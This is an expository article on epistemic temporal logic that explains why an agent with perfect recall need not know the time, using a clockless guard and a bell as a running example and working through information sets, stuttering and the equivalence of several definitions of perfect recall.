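# Perfect recall and the perception of time: why remembering everything does not require a clock

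## Histories, information sets and clocks

In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, an agent has perfect recall if it keeps all the information it ever had and uses it to rule out states of the world that conflict with it. An agent is synchronous if it can always tell how much time has passed. The agent may be a person, a player in a game or a process in a computer network. Computer scientists, game theorists and logicians define perfect recall differently, and under some of their definitions an agent with perfect recall must also have a clock. Witzel (2010), in *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators in S5 and sub-S5*, argues that a definition of perfect recall should neither assume nor imply that agents perceive time. The choice of definition affects the axioms that govern knowledge over time and how one describes forgetful players in a game.

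Perfect recall does not guarantee that an agent knows the time, though the two properties are easy to confuse. An agent that remembers everything can count the hours only if every hour leaves a trace. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) point out in *Reasoning About Knowledge* that an agent without a clock can sense that something has happened only when its own state changes. An hour that leaves the agent's state unchanged therefore adds nothing to its memory.

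Most of the standard examples have a clock, which tends to hide the fact that perfect recall does not require one. Players in a game take turns, which typically makes successive situations look different to them. Many computer protocols proceed in numbered rounds. Fagin and colleagues observe that linguists who analyse a conversation usually assume, without saying so, that the speakers share a clock or talk in structured steps. Current terminology can also obscure the difference between synchrony and perfect recall. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) uses a logic of knowledge whose semantics is called "synchronous perfect recall", as if the two were a single property.

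Other work separates perfect recall from access to a clock. *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025) gives perfect recall to the threads of a concurrent program, although a thread's information does not change when other threads take steps. Balbiani and van Ditmarsch (2026), in *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge*, start from an older logic whose agents have no memory but are all aware of a global clock. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi (2004), in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, treat perfect recall and synchrony as two of four assumptions that a modeller can adopt or drop separately, which gives sixteen combinations.

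### Histories and trees

Epistemic temporal logic (ETL) is a logic of knowledge and events, and it needs little machinery. An event is one step in the evolution of the world. Nobody has to perform it, and it may go completely unnoticed. A history is a finite sequence of events, and it stands for one state of the world together with its past. If h is a history and e an event, then he is the history in which e happens right after h. A history is a prefix of every history that continues it, and those longer histories are its extensions. (By convention each history is also a prefix and an extension of itself.)

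A model contains only the histories that can actually occur. Logicians call this set of histories the protocol. The only condition on it is that it contains every prefix of its members, so if a sequence of events can happen, each of its initial stretches can too. Pacuit stresses in *Some Comments on History Based Structures* that any set with this property counts as a protocol, even if no procedure could generate it, although the word suggests a procedure that somebody follows.

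The running example is a guard who sits in a windowless room for two hours. In each hour, either the room is silent (event t) or a bell rings (event b). The bell rings at most once. The six possible histories are the empty history at the start of the shift, t and b after one hour, and tt, tb and bt after two. They form a tree whose root, the empty history, branches into t and b. History t branches into tt and tb, while b continues only to bt because the bell cannot ring again.

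A tree has a single starting state. If the agent may be unsure how things began, the model has to be a forest, which is a set of trees. In poker, for example, each deal of the cards starts its own tree. Van Benthem and Pacuit (2006) note in *The Tree of Knowledge in Action* that using one tree amounts to assuming that agents know the protocol. The guard, for instance, knows that the bell rings at most once. If he also suspected that someone had disconnected it, the model would need a second tree containing only silent hours.

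### What the agent considers possible

The tree describes what can happen, and a relation ~ between its histories describes what the agent can tell about it. We write h ~ h' when the agent at h considers h' possible. *Merging Frameworks for Interaction* (van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues, 2008) describes this as h' looking the same to the agent as h. The agent's information set at h, written [h], is the set of all histories the agent considers possible at h. The term comes from game theory, where an information set is the set of positions a player cannot tell apart when it is her turn to move.

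The guard has no clock. He remembers whether the bell has rung, and nothing else in the room gives him a clue. A construction of Pacuit's turns this description into information sets. List the events that the agent sees, strike all others out of each history, and treat two histories as indistinguishable when the same string remains. The guard hears the bell, but a silent hour makes no impression on him, so every t goes. Nothing remains of the empty history, t and tt. A single b remains of b, tb and bt. He therefore has two information sets:

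| History | Hours passed | Has the bell rung? | Silent hours since the ring | Guard's information set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | no | – | {empty, t, tt} |
| t | 1 | no | – | {empty, t, tt} |
| tt | 2 | no | – | {empty, t, tt} |
| b | 1 | yes | 0 | {b, tb, bt} |
| tb | 2 | yes | 0 | {b, tb, bt} |
| bt | 2 | yes | 1 | {b, tb, bt} |

Statements about knowledge are true or false at a history. On the usual reading, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, an agent knows something if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. So Kφ ("the agent knows φ") is true at h exactly if φ is true at every history in [h]. Lφ ("the agent considers φ possible") is true at h if φ is true at one or more histories in [h]. Lφ abbreviates ¬K¬φ, since considering φ possible means not knowing that φ is false. ETL also has an operator for events. The formula ⟨e⟩φ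 is true at h if e can happen next and φ is true after e happens.

At bt, the guard is at the end of a shift in which the bell rang during the first hour. His information set is {b, tb, bt}. The statement r, that the bell has rung, is true at all three histories, so Kr holds. The statement j, that the bell rang within the last hour, is true at b and tb but false at bt, so Lj and L¬j both hold. He therefore knows that the bell has rung but not how long ago. He also does not know that his shift is over, because the statement d, that two hours have passed, is true at tb and bt but false at b.

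Once he has heard the bell, he knows that he will not hear it again, because at b, tb and bt it cannot ring again during the shift. Until he hears it, he does not know whether it can still ring. It can at the empty history and at t, but at tt the shift has ended without a ring, and he cannot distinguish these three histories. If the bell does ring, he knows at once that it has rung, so ⟨b⟩Kr holds at the empty history and at t.

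Nothing so far restricts the relation ~. The usual restriction, S5, makes it an equivalence relation, which means that each history is indistinguishable from itself, h ~ h' holds whenever h' ~ h does, and if h ~ h' and h' ~ h'' then h ~ h''. Under S5, information sets divide the histories into non-overlapping blocks, as the guard's two sets do, and all the histories in a block have the same information set.

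Three principles about knowledge follow. First, whatever the agent knows is true (Kφ → φ), because the actual history is always among those it considers possible. Second, an agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ (Kφ → KKφ), because if φ is true throughout a block, so is Kφ. Third, by the same reasoning, an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not know φ (¬Kφ → K¬Kφ). For example, the guard at bt does not know that two hours have passed, and he knows that he does not know this.

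S5 cannot model a guard who wrongly believes that the bell has rung. That requires a weaker relation, under which the set of histories he considers possible can exclude the actual one. Even with a weaker relation, the truth clause for K implies that the agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. This idealisation, which philosophers discuss as the problem of logical omniscience, is plainly false of human beings. It is useful here because, with it, the guard never overlooks an inference, so if he does not know the time, the reason is what he has perceived and retained.

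### Runs, points and local states

Much of the literature on perfect recall uses the vocabulary of distributed-systems theory, which studies processes on separate machines that exchange messages. An agent's local state holds all the information it has access to at a given moment. The local states of all agents, together with the state of their environment, make up a global state. A run assigns a global state to each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a point is a run together with a particular time. An agent cannot distinguish two points if it is in the same local state at both.

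In translation, a run becomes a complete history, a point becomes the finite history up to that moment, and the local state corresponds to the information set. Requiring all runs to begin in the same global state corresponds to requiring the histories to form a tree rather than a forest. Pacuit shows that translating in either direction preserves the truth of every formula about knowledge and linear time, so definitions and results about recall can move between the two frameworks with small adjustments. The frameworks differ in their intended use, with runs suited to agents that execute programs and histories suited to conversations and other social situations.

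### Synchronicity

Distributed-systems theorists measure time on a clock outside the system, which the agents may or may not be able to read. The clock can count steps instead of minutes, such as each bet or discard in a model of poker. In ETL, the length of a history (the number of events in it) takes the place of this clock. For the guard, each event lasts an hour, so the length of a history equals the number of hours that have passed.

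A model is synchronous if h ~ h' always implies that h and h' have equal length. The time is then the same at every history in an information set, so by the truth clause for K the agent knows what time it is. Conversely, under S5, if an agent knows the time at every history, then no information set contains histories of different lengths.

The guard's model is asynchronous because at the start of his shift he considers both the empty history and t possible, and their lengths are 0 and 1. One such pair is enough to make a model asynchronous, so the term covers an agent that loses count once as well as one that never has any idea of the time. A second guard is deaf but wears a watch. His information sets are {empty}, {t, b} and {tt, tb, bt}. His model is synchronous, but after the first hour he never knows whether the bell has rung. Synchronicity requires an agent to know the time, but not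 which events have occurred.

A synchronous agent's information set changes at every event e, even if the agent learns only that time has passed, because the histories h and he differ in length. Halpern and colleagues mention a 1986 definition that compared only points on the same run, so an agent counted as synchronous if it could always tell the present from its own past and future. This definition is weaker in general. Suppose a third guard has the information sets {empty}, {t}, {b, tt}, {tb} and {bt}. No set contains two stages of the same shift, so he meets the older definition, but at b he cannot tell whether one hour has passed or two. The older and current definitions agree for agents with perfect recall.

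The truth clause for K can also introduce a clock, without any explicit assumption about the relation ~. For ease of presentation, Pacuit first states a clause restricted to indistinguishable histories of the same length as the actual one, and then gives the general clause for agents who do not share a clock. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* builds the same-length restriction into its definition of knowledge. The two clauses agree in a synchronous model, because indistinguishable histories there always have the same length. They differ for the first guard. Under the same-length clause, bt is compared only with tb, and b is left out. Two hours have passed at both bt and tb, so Kd is true at bt, and the guard knows that his shift is over although he has neither a watch nor a memory of the silent hours.

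## What it means to remember everything and rule out inconsistent states

An agent with perfect recall can still lose knowledge. At the start of his shift, the guard knows that he does not know that the bell has rung (K¬Kr). When the bell rings, he learns r, so K¬Kr becomes false, although he has forgotten nothing. Witzel uses this pattern to distinguish perfect recall from the preservation of knowledge, since an agent who learns p can no longer know that he doesn't know p. The guard also stops knowing that the bell has not rung, because this is no longer true.

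Knowledge can disappear even if the agent forgets nothing and the world stays the same. Fagin and colleagues describe a knowledge base that stores, in order, every fact an informant supplies about an unchanging world. Suppose that p is true, that the knowledge base has no information about p, and that the informant supplies the sentence "p is true and you do not know it". The sentence is true when it arrives, and the knowledge base can infer p from that. Once the knowledge base knows p, the sentence is false and nobody can know it, even though the sentence is still in storage.

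Perfect recall therefore means retaining information, though individual items of knowledge may come and go. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern (2018) describes an agent whose local state keeps growing as it learns. The agent forgets if its state loses information from one moment to the next. Some knowledge does persist under perfect recall. Halpern and colleagues show that if the agent knows that φ is true and will remain true, it will always know φ. For example, once the guard has heard the bell, he knows that "the bell has rung" will stay true, so he goes on knowing it for the rest of his shift.

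### Two ways to rule out a state

An agent with perfect recall must retain information and also use it to exclude states of the world. The third guard of the previous section, whose information sets are {empty}, {t}, {b, tt}, {tb} and {bt}, fails to do the second. Suppose that both hours of his shift are silent. After the first hour his information set is {t}, so he knows exactly what has happened. After the second it is {b, tt}, so he considers it possible that only one hour has passed and that the bell rang during it. With perfect recall he could exclude b, and Witzel distinguishes two lines of reasoning that would let him do so.

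If he were at b, he would have gone straight from the information set {empty} to the information set {b, tt}. But he was in {t} in between, and if he remembers that, he can conclude that he is not at b.

Alternatively, he could start from what he had already ruled out. After the first hour he was certain that he was at t, so the current history must be t or an extension of t, and b is neither. This reasoning requires him to remember only his latest information set, rather than the whole series, and to understand how the world can develop.

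Both lines of reasoning assume that the agent has access to certain parts of the model. Witzel points out that ETL does not specify whether the agent can inspect information sets and trees or whether these are only the modeller's tools. What it means to lose no information depends on which information the modeller ascribes to the agent.

### The experience condition and the history condition

Each line of reasoning leads to a definition. The agent's epistemic experience along a history e1e2…en is the sequence of information sets it has passed through:

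EE(e1e2…en) = [empty] [e1] [e1e2] … [e1e2…en]

The same information set may occur several times in a row, which is called stuttering. Because an agent cannot tell apart two moments at which it has the same information set, Witzel collapses each such repetition into a single entry before comparing experiences, a step that matters for the perception of time. EE(h) ≈ EE(h') means that the two sequences are identical once stuttering is collapsed. The experience condition is then:

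If h ~ h', then EE(h) ≈ EE(h').

The history condition concerns a single event e and what the agent considered possible just before it:

If he ~ h', then h ~ h'' for some prefix h'' of h'.

In other words, every history in [he] extends some history in [h] by zero or more events. If the agent considers h' possible after e, it must already have considered h' or an earlier stage of it possible before e.

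The literature usually starts from the experience condition. The history condition served mainly as a technical characterisation of it until Witzel gave the history condition its own motivation. Neither condition refers to the agent's own actions. Game theorists also expect a player to remember these, and Bonanno (2004), in *Memory and perfect recall in extensive games*, treats memory of them as an independent kind of memory.

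The first guard, who hears the bell but has no watch, satisfies both conditions. Let A be his information set {empty, t, tt} and B his information set {b, tb, bt}. His experiences are as follows:

| History | Information sets along the way | After collapsing stuttering |
|---|---|---|
| empty | A | A |
| t | A A | A |
| tt | A A A | A |
| b | A B | A B |
| tb | A A B | A B |
| bt | A B B | A B |

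All three histories in A give the experience A, and all three in B give the experience A B, so the experience condition holds.

We can check the history condition for each of the five single steps in the tree. The steps from the empty history to t, from t to tt and from b to bt leave the guard's information set unchanged, so the condition holds because every history extends itself. The steps from the empty history to b and from t to tb take him from A to B, and the condition holds because every history in B extends the empty history, which is in A. At bt the guard cannot tell how long ago the bell rang, but he has not forgotten this, because he never had the information that would have told him.

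### The simplest case of forgetting

An example with three histories is enough to show an agent forgetting. Suppose a lamp goes on (e1) and then off (e2), and the agent's state records only whether the lamp is currently lit. The histories are empty, e1 and e1e2, and the information sets are {empty, e1e2} and {e1}. At e1 the agent knows that the lamp has been on. At e1e2 it no longer knows this, because it cannot rule out the empty history, in which the lamp has not yet been on.

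The two experiences to compare are:

EE(empty) = {empty, e1e2}

EE(e1e2) = {empty, e1e2} {e1} {empty, e1e2}

No set occurs twice in a row, so there is nothing to collapse. The sequences differ even though empty ~ e1e2, so the experience condition fails. The history condition also fails, at the step from e1 to e1e2, because the agent considers only e1 possible before e2 but afterwards considers the empty history possible, which does not extend e1.

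An agent can confuse different times and still have perfect recall. A blind agent in the same situation has the single information set {empty, e1, e1e2}. It confuses more moments than the sighted agent, yet it satisfies both conditions because it never had any information to lose. An agent can therefore go from imperfect to perfect recall by perceiving less.

The lamp also shows that a common paraphrase of perfect recall is too loose. Halpern and colleagues, and later Bucheli (2015) in *Some Notes on Temporal Justification Logic*, explain that if an agent with perfect recall considers a run possible now, it must have considered that run possible at all earlier times. Read literally, this requirement is met by the sighted agent, because there is only one run, in which the lamp goes on and then off, and the agent considers it possible throughout. But the agent forgets how far the run has progressed.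 The formal definitions exclude this case because they allow a match only among the stages of h' up to h' itself. The empty history has no earlier stage that could match e1, and e1 itself does not count because it comes later on the run.

An agent with perfect recall never returns to an information set it has left. If it did, its experience at the later visit would consist of its experience at the earlier visit plus what it experienced in between. It would then have different experiences at two moments it could not distinguish, which perfect recall rules out.

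### Why the two conditions coincide

Under S5, a model satisfies the experience condition if and only if it satisfies the history condition. Witzel derives this from a proposition about distributed systems in van der Meyden's *Axioms for knowledge and time in distributed systems with perfect recall* (1994), and also gives a direct proof for histories.

Suppose first that the experience condition holds and that he ~ h'. The set [h] occurs in the experience of he, because the agent passed through h to reach he. Collapsing stuttering deletes repetitions but never deletes a set altogether, so [h] also occurs in the experience of h'. Some prefix h'' of h' therefore has the information set [h], so h ~ h'', as the history condition requires.

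The proof of the converse is by induction on the combined length of two indistinguishable histories. If both are empty, their experiences agree trivially. Otherwise, at least one has a last event. Write that history as he, where e is its last event, and call the other h'. Assume that experiences agree for all indistinguishable pairs with a smaller combined length. By the history condition, h is indistinguishable from some prefix h'' of h'.

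If h'' is h', then h ~ h', so EE(h) ≈ EE(h') by the induction hypothesis. Since h, h' and he are in the same information set, the event e only adds a repetition to the agent's experience, so EE(he) ≈ EE(h').

If h'' is shorter than h', then h' also has a last event. Let g be h' without that event. We apply the history condition in the opposite direction, from h' back to g, and find that g is indistinguishable from some prefix k of he. If k is he itself, the argument of the previous paragraph applies with the roles of the two histories exchanged.

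In the remaining case, k is a prefix of h, and the induction hypothesis gives EE(h) ≈ EE(h'') and EE(g) ≈ EE(k). Because h'' is a prefix of g, the collapsed experience of h is an initial part of the collapsed experience of g. Because k is a prefix of h, the reverse is also true. Two sequences that are initial parts of each other are identical, so EE(h) ≈ EE(g). Since he ~ h', their last events add the same information set to both experiences, so EE(he) ≈ EE(h').

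The proof relies on S5 in two places. It applies the history condition from either side, which requires the relation ~ to be symmetric, and it assumes that indistinguishable histories have the same information set. Without S5, neither condition implies the other.

### Four equivalent forms

Halpern and colleagues list four equivalent ways to define perfect recall. They use runs and local states, but the definitions carry over to histories. Let the stages of a history be its prefixes, from the empty history up to the history itself. An agent has perfect recall if any of the following holds for all indistinguishable histories h and h':

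(a) The agent has gone through the same sequence of local states in h and h', apart from stuttering.

(b) We can cut h and h' into the same number of consecutive blocks of stages, so that every stage in a block of h is indistinguishable from every stage in the corresponding block of h'.

(c) If h is not empty and g is the stage one event before h, then either g is indistinguishable from h', or g is indistinguishable from some earlier stage of h' and every stage of h' after that one is indistinguishable from h.

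(d) Every stage of h is indistinguishable from some stage of h'.

Form (a) is the experience condition, with local states in place of information sets. Form (b) also aligns the two pasts explicitly. For the guard's histories tb and bt, the blocks are {empty, t} and {tb} for tb, and {empty} and {b, bt} for bt, so the silent first hour of tb lines up with the moment before bt began. Sequences that align in this way are called "concordant". In van der Meyden's lecture slides *Properties of Knowledge and Time*, an agent goes through the local states aaabbaacc… in one run and abaaaaaaaaaaaaaacc… in another. The two are concordant because both reduce to abac…, although the agent stays in the second a far longer in the second run.

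Form (c) breaks the alignment down into single steps. It resembles the history condition but adds that the agent is already in its present state at every stage between the match for g and the end of h'. For example, if we step back from tb to t, the match on the other side is the empty history, and the later stages b and bt are both indistinguishable from tb. This added detail helps prove axioms that describe what an agent knows until something changes.

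Form (d) is the easiest to check. It looks the weakest because it does not require the matches to come in the right order. Halpern and Vardi used it as their definition in 1986 and called it "no forgetting". The history condition is the special case of (d) in which the stage of h is one event back. Conversely, we can apply the history condition to step back through h one event at a time, finding a match for every stage. Each match is at the same stage of h' as the previous match or at an earlier stage, so the matches come in the right order after all.

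For a single pair of histories, (d) is weaker than (a). Suppose an agent goes through the local states a, b, c in one history and a, c, b, c in another. At the end of both, every stage of either history has a match in the other, so this pair satisfies (d) even though the two experiences differ. The agent does not have perfect recall, and (d) fails for another pair. After one event of the second history, the agent is also in state c, having gone through only a and c. It cannot distinguish this point from the end of the first history, whose stage b has no match here. The four forms are equivalent because each must hold for all indistinguishable pairs in the model.

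Perfect recall has a mirror image, which Halpern and colleagues call no learning. If an agent cannot distinguish two points, it will go through the same sequence of local states from both, apart from stuttering. The counterpart of (d) is too weak to guarantee this, because it requires only that every later stage of one run have a match somewhere later in the other. If one run continues a, b, c, b, c, … and another a, c, b, c, b, …, every later stage has a match, because b and c recur for ever. But no learning fails, because the agent cannot distinguish the two points at which it is in state a, and it goes to b from one and to c from the other. This problem does not arise for (d), because each run has a beginning, so matches cannot be pushed back into the past indefinitely.

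### How much memory perfect recall takes

Van der Meyden describes perfect recall in a distributed system as requiring each processor's state to include a record of all its previous states. An agent with perfect recall never returns to a local state it has left, so it needs a new one for every change. If the lamp goes on and off for ever, an agent that notices each change must distinguish the tenth dark period from the eleventh, and no finite number of local states is enough. Halpern and colleagues conclude that perfect recall requires an unbounded number of local states in general. Each of Witzel's models needs only finitely many, because he assumes that the set of possible histories is finite, but the number still depends on the model.

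How much an agent with perfect recall must remember depends on how often its state changes. The guard without a watch needs two information sets however long his shift is, one for before the bell and one for after it. The deaf guard with a watch needs a new one every hour, which makes nine over an eight-hour shift. If a guard has both a watch and good hearing, and the bell may ring or stay silent independently in each hour, he must distinguish all 256 possible sequences at the end of an eight-hour shift, and 511 histories over the shift as a whole. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* explains that in a synchronous system the local state changes at every tick, so an agent with perfect recall must encode the entire sequence of its earlier states in its current one.

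People and computers have limited memory, and Halpern regards imperfect recall as the norm for both, but he thinks it is natural in many cases to model agents as if they did not forget. One reason is that a modeller can ascribe a memory to an agent that does not physically have one. *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* defines each thread's record as its initial local state, its local state after each step it has taken, and its current local state. Two points are indistinguishable to the thread exactly when these records are the same. The thread itself stores only its current variables and its position in the program, so under this analysis it may still know a value that it overwrote long ago.

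## Why perfect recall does not give a sense of time

Perfect recall and synchronicity are independent, so an agent can have both, either one alone, or neither. An example with four guards is enough to prove this. They all work the same two-hour shift, so they share the same tree of six histories, and they differ only in what they perceive and retain.

### Four guards on the same shift

| | Perfect recall | No perfect recall |
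|---|---|---|
| No clock | Knows whether the bell has rung: {empty, t, tt}, {b, tb, bt} | Knows whether the bell rang in the last hour: {empty, t, tt, bt}, {b, tb} |
| Clock | Knows the exact history: {empty}, {t}, {b}, {tt}, {tb}, {bt} | Knows the time and whether the bell has rung: {empty}, {t}, {b}, {tt}, {tb, bt} |

The guard at the top left, who has good hearing and no watch, has perfect recall but no clock.

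The guard at the bottom left has a watch, good hearing and a perfect memory. This guard can tell any two different histories apart, so indistinguishable histories trivially have the same length and give the same experience.

The guard at the bottom right also wears a watch, but he remembers only that the bell has rung and forgets when. He confuses only the histories tb and bt. Both last two hours, so he is synchronous. His experience is {empty} {t} {tb, bt} at tb and {empty} {b} {tb, bt} at bt. He confuses the two histories even though these experiences differ, so he does not have perfect recall. The history condition also fails, because at t he considered only t possible, but after the bell rings he considers bt possible, and bt does not extend t.

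The last guard, at the top right, knows only whether the bell rang in the past hour. He cannot distinguish the empty history from t, so he has no clock. At b he knows that the bell has rung, but one silent hour later, at bt, he can no longer rule out the empty history. His experience at bt consists of three information sets, the last identical to the first, whereas at the empty history it consists of one.

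The same four combinations appear in software that checks whether a system meets its specification. In *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, Huang and van der Meyden interpret knowledge under four semantics. Under the observational semantics, an agent has only its current observation. Under the clock semantics, it also has the time. Under synchronous perfect recall, it has the whole sequence of its observations, and under asynchronous perfect recall, it has that sequence with consecutive repetitions removed.

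Suppose a guard observes each hour whether the bell has just rung. The observational semantics then gives the guard at the top right of the table, and synchronous perfect recall gives the one at the bottom left. The clock semantics and asynchronous perfect recall give guards slightly different from those in the table, but with the same combinations of properties. Under the clock semantics, he confuses tt with bt. Under asynchronous perfect recall, his information sets are {empty, t, tt}, {b, tb} and {bt}, because he notices when silence follows the ring.

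An agent can have perfect recall even under the observational semantics if its current observation contains everything it has learned. If the bell switches on a light that stays on, a guard who sees only the light forgets nothing, and his information sets are {empty, t, tt} and {b, tb, bt}.

### Why stuttering has to be collapsed

The experience condition allows the guard at the top left only because it collapses stuttering. Without this collapsing, a history of length n would give a sequence of n + 1 information sets, one for the starting state and one for each event. If indistinguishable histories had to give identical sequences, they would have to be equally long, and every agent with perfect recall would be synchronous.

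This stricter condition misclassifies agents that have forgotten nothing. For the guard without a watch, where A is again {empty, t, tt}, the empty history gives the sequence A and the history t gives the sequence A A. The sequences differ, but he cannot distinguish the two histories, so he would count as forgetful. So would the blind agent of the previous section, who has a single information set and never learns anything.

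The stricter condition is equivalent to perfect recall plus a clock. We have just seen that it implies a clock, and it implies perfect recall because identical sequences remain identical when we collapse them. For the converse, Halpern and colleagues observe that if an agent with perfect recall and a clock cannot distinguish two points at time n, it could not distinguish the two runs one step earlier either. Repeating this argument back to time 0 shows that the two experiences match entry by entry. Some definitions, such as synchronous perfect recall (sPR), build in a clock this way.

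Witzel collapses repetitions because the agent cannot tell them apart, which is easy to check under S5. If an event e leaves the information set unchanged, then h and he are indistinguishable. After e, the agent therefore considers it possible that it is still at h, where the repetition has not yet happened, so it does not know how many times in a row the set has occurred. If the agent kept a tally, the tally would be part of its state, so the information set would change with every count and there would be no repetition to collapse.

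Collapsing removes only consecutive repetitions, so it does not hide forgetting. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that goes through the local states l, l, l′, l, l from time 0 to time 4. Its collapsed sequence, l, l′, l, still shows the return to l, which an agent with perfect recall never makes.

The history condition allows for unnoticed time in a different way, through the words "zero or more events". An agent may fail to notice an event (zero), or may think that several events could have occurred when only one did (more). For example, when the bell rings in the first hour, the guard without a watch considers tb possible, which is two events after the start of the shift.

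### Order without duration

If an agent has perfect recall, all the histories it considers possible give the same collapsed experience. It therefore knows which information sets it has passed through and in what order, but not, in general, how long it spent in any of them. The guard without a watch knows there was a period before the bell and then a period after it. But his record of an eight-hour shift would be the same whether the bell rang after one hour of silence or seven.

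He knows the order of his own states, but not always the order of events. If the shift contained one silent hour (t) and one ring (b), he does not know which came first, because he cannot tell tb from bt.

A record of changes still contains some information about time. Each change of state requires at least one event, so an agent that has changed state k times knows that at least k events have occurred. After the bell, the guard knows that at least an hour has passed. He can set an upper limit only from what he knows about the world, in this case that the shift lasts two hours. The Sleeping Beauty puzzle raises the further question of how probable he should consider the times in between.

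### When memory amounts to a clock

We say that an agent notices an event e at a history h if e changes the agent's information set, so that [he] differs from [h]. Under S5, an agent with perfect recall is synchronous if and only if it notices every event.

A synchronous agent notices every event e, even without perfect recall, because it can distinguish h from he by their lengths. Conversely, suppose that an agent has perfect recall and notices every event. Its information set then changes with every event, so its experience has no stuttering to collapse. If h and h' are indistinguishable, their experiences are identical and have the same number of entries, so the histories are equally long and the agent is synchronous.

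Without perfect recall, an agent can notice every event and still not know later how many have happened. The sighted agent from the previous section notices the lamp go on and then off, but afterwards it cannot tell whether the lamp changed twice or not at all.

This result also explains why the weaker 1986 definition of synchronicity is harmless when agents have perfect recall. That definition requires an agent to distinguish any two moments of the same run. Noticing every event is weaker still, since the agent need only distinguish neighbouring moments. The current definition implies the 1986 one, which implies that the agent notices every event. With perfect recall, noticing every event implies the current definition, so all three are equivalent. In a footnote, Halpern and colleagues mention a proof by induction that the 1986 and current definitions agree in this case. Counting the entries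 in the experience gives the same result directly.

Without perfect recall, the three definitions are not equivalent. The agent watching the lamp notices every event but does not meet the 1986 definition. The guard from the first section, who confuses b with tt, meets the 1986 definition but not the current one.

A regular signal can therefore let an agent with perfect recall tell the time. Suppose the guard without a watch has a device that clicks at the end of every hour. The clicks are all alike, so no single click indicates the time. But if he remembers every click, he can count them, which gives him the same information sets as the guard who has a watch and a perfect memory. If he forgets each click at once, he can't count them, and the device doesn't help him track the time. The device changes the guard's state each hour, and Witzel remarks that one formulation of synchronous perfect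 recall likewise implies that the mere ticking of a clock affects the agent's mental state.

If the device clicks less often, the guard knows the time only approximately. Suppose it clicks every third hour and he notices nothing else. After four clicks he knows that 12, 13 or 14 hours have passed. As long as he knows the clicks are regular, there are never more than three possibilities, however long he sits there. He is less certain if the clicks are irregular. If up to two silent hours can precede each click and follow the last one, four clicks could mean anything from 4 to 14 hours, and the range widens with every further click.

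### Has the guard lost anything?

Like the blind agent, a guard who doesn't notice two hours passing has forgotten nothing, because he never knew how many hours had passed.

The guard who has a watch but forgets when the bell rang does not have perfect recall. At b he knows that the bell rang in the first hour. At bt he no longer knows this, although it remains true for the rest of the shift. If an agent with perfect recall knows that something is true and will remain true, it never stops knowing it.

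A harder case is an agent that knows the time at first but not later. Suppose the guard can see from a wall clock that his shift is just beginning, but someone removes the clock during the first hour. His information sets are {empty}, {t, tt}, {b, bt} and {tb}. He can distinguish tb from b because at tb he remembers a time when the clock was gone but the bell had not yet rung. The histories within each set give the same collapsed experience, so he has perfect recall. At the start he knows that no time has passed, but at tt he does not know whether one hour has passed or two.

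He has still forgotten nothing. At the start he knew that no time had passed, but that has become false, and nobody can know a falsehood. He remembers that the shift was just beginning when he last saw the clock. He doesn't know how much time has passed since then, and he never did. He must also have noticed the event after which he no longer knew the time. An agent that knows the time considers only histories of one length possible, and the next event makes the actual history longer, so under S5 the agent always notices that event.

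People have a rough sense of time even in a windowless room, because they get hungry and tired and their thoughts change. A modeller can represent this by letting the guard's state change as he gets hungrier. The guard will then know more about the time, because he has more changes to remember.

### Processes without a shared clock

Many agents in asynchronous computing are like the guard without a watch. Parikh and Ramanujam (2003) describe processes that exchange messages and know only their own local histories. A local history is the string of events that the process has seen, and Pacuit's method of striking out unseen events produces such strings. Only events that the process sees lengthen the string. Two histories with the same string therefore give the same collapsed experience, and Witzel notes that the processes have perfect recall without any further assumption.

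Witzel also shows that an S5 model arises in this way exactly when each agent has perfect recall and there is a fixed set of events that it can distinguish from all others. In such a model, noticing an event means seeing which event it is. By the result above, an agent can have a clock only if it sees every event and therefore knows the entire history. The deaf guard with a watch does not fit such a model, because he notices that an hour has passed without knowing what happened in it.

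According to Witzel, agents in a later version by Pacuit and others have a clock as well as perfect recall. We can get this effect by replacing each unseen event with a blank instead of striking it out. For the guard who hears the bell, tb becomes a blank followed by b, and bt becomes b followed by a blank. Although the blanks contain no information about what happened, he can count them, so he can now distinguish all six histories.

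The threads in *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* record slightly more than the sequence of their distinct local states, because every step a thread takes adds an entry to its record, even if the step leaves its local state unchanged. A thread can therefore count its own steps, but the other threads may have taken any number of steps between any two of them, including none. A thread waiting in a loop for another to finish knows how many times it has gone round the loop, but not how long it has been waiting.

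According to one lemma in that work, which relies on the absence of a clock, a thread still knows anything it knew just after its own last step. Its record has not changed since then, so neither has its information set. Because knowledge has to be true and other threads could have altered the shared memory in the meantime, the lemma also limits what the thread could have known just after that step. Suppose the thread has just read a shared variable and found the value 0, and another thread can change this value at any time. Even immediately after the reading, the first thread cannot exclude that the other has already acted. It knows that the value was 0 when it read it, but not that the value is 0 now.

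This limit applies to the paper's main example, Peterson's algorithm, which keeps two threads from entering a critical section of a program at the same time. A thread waits in a loop until it reads values that permit it to enter. On entering, it knows that the condition for waiting was false just before its last step. To conclude that the other thread is not in the critical section now, the proof needs additional assumptions about which variables each thread may change.

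Agents without a clock also find it harder to learn what others know. *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication* cites Chandy and Misra's result on which messages agents in an asynchronous system must exchange to know about one another's knowledge. With a clock, agents can also learn from silence. If a warning always arrives within an hour, an agent with a watch knows after an hour of silence that nobody sent one. An agent with perfect memory but no watch cannot conclude this, because it does not know when the hour is up.

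Balbiani and van Ditmarsch study groups of agents who pool everything they know. Suppose Anne knows p, Bill knows that p implies q, and Cath knows both of these facts about them. After Anne and Bill pool their knowledge, both know q. If all three share a clock and this exchange is the event that has just happened, Cath learns that it happened and knows that Anne and Bill know q. Without a clock, she does not notice the exchange and still considers it possible that Anne does not know q.

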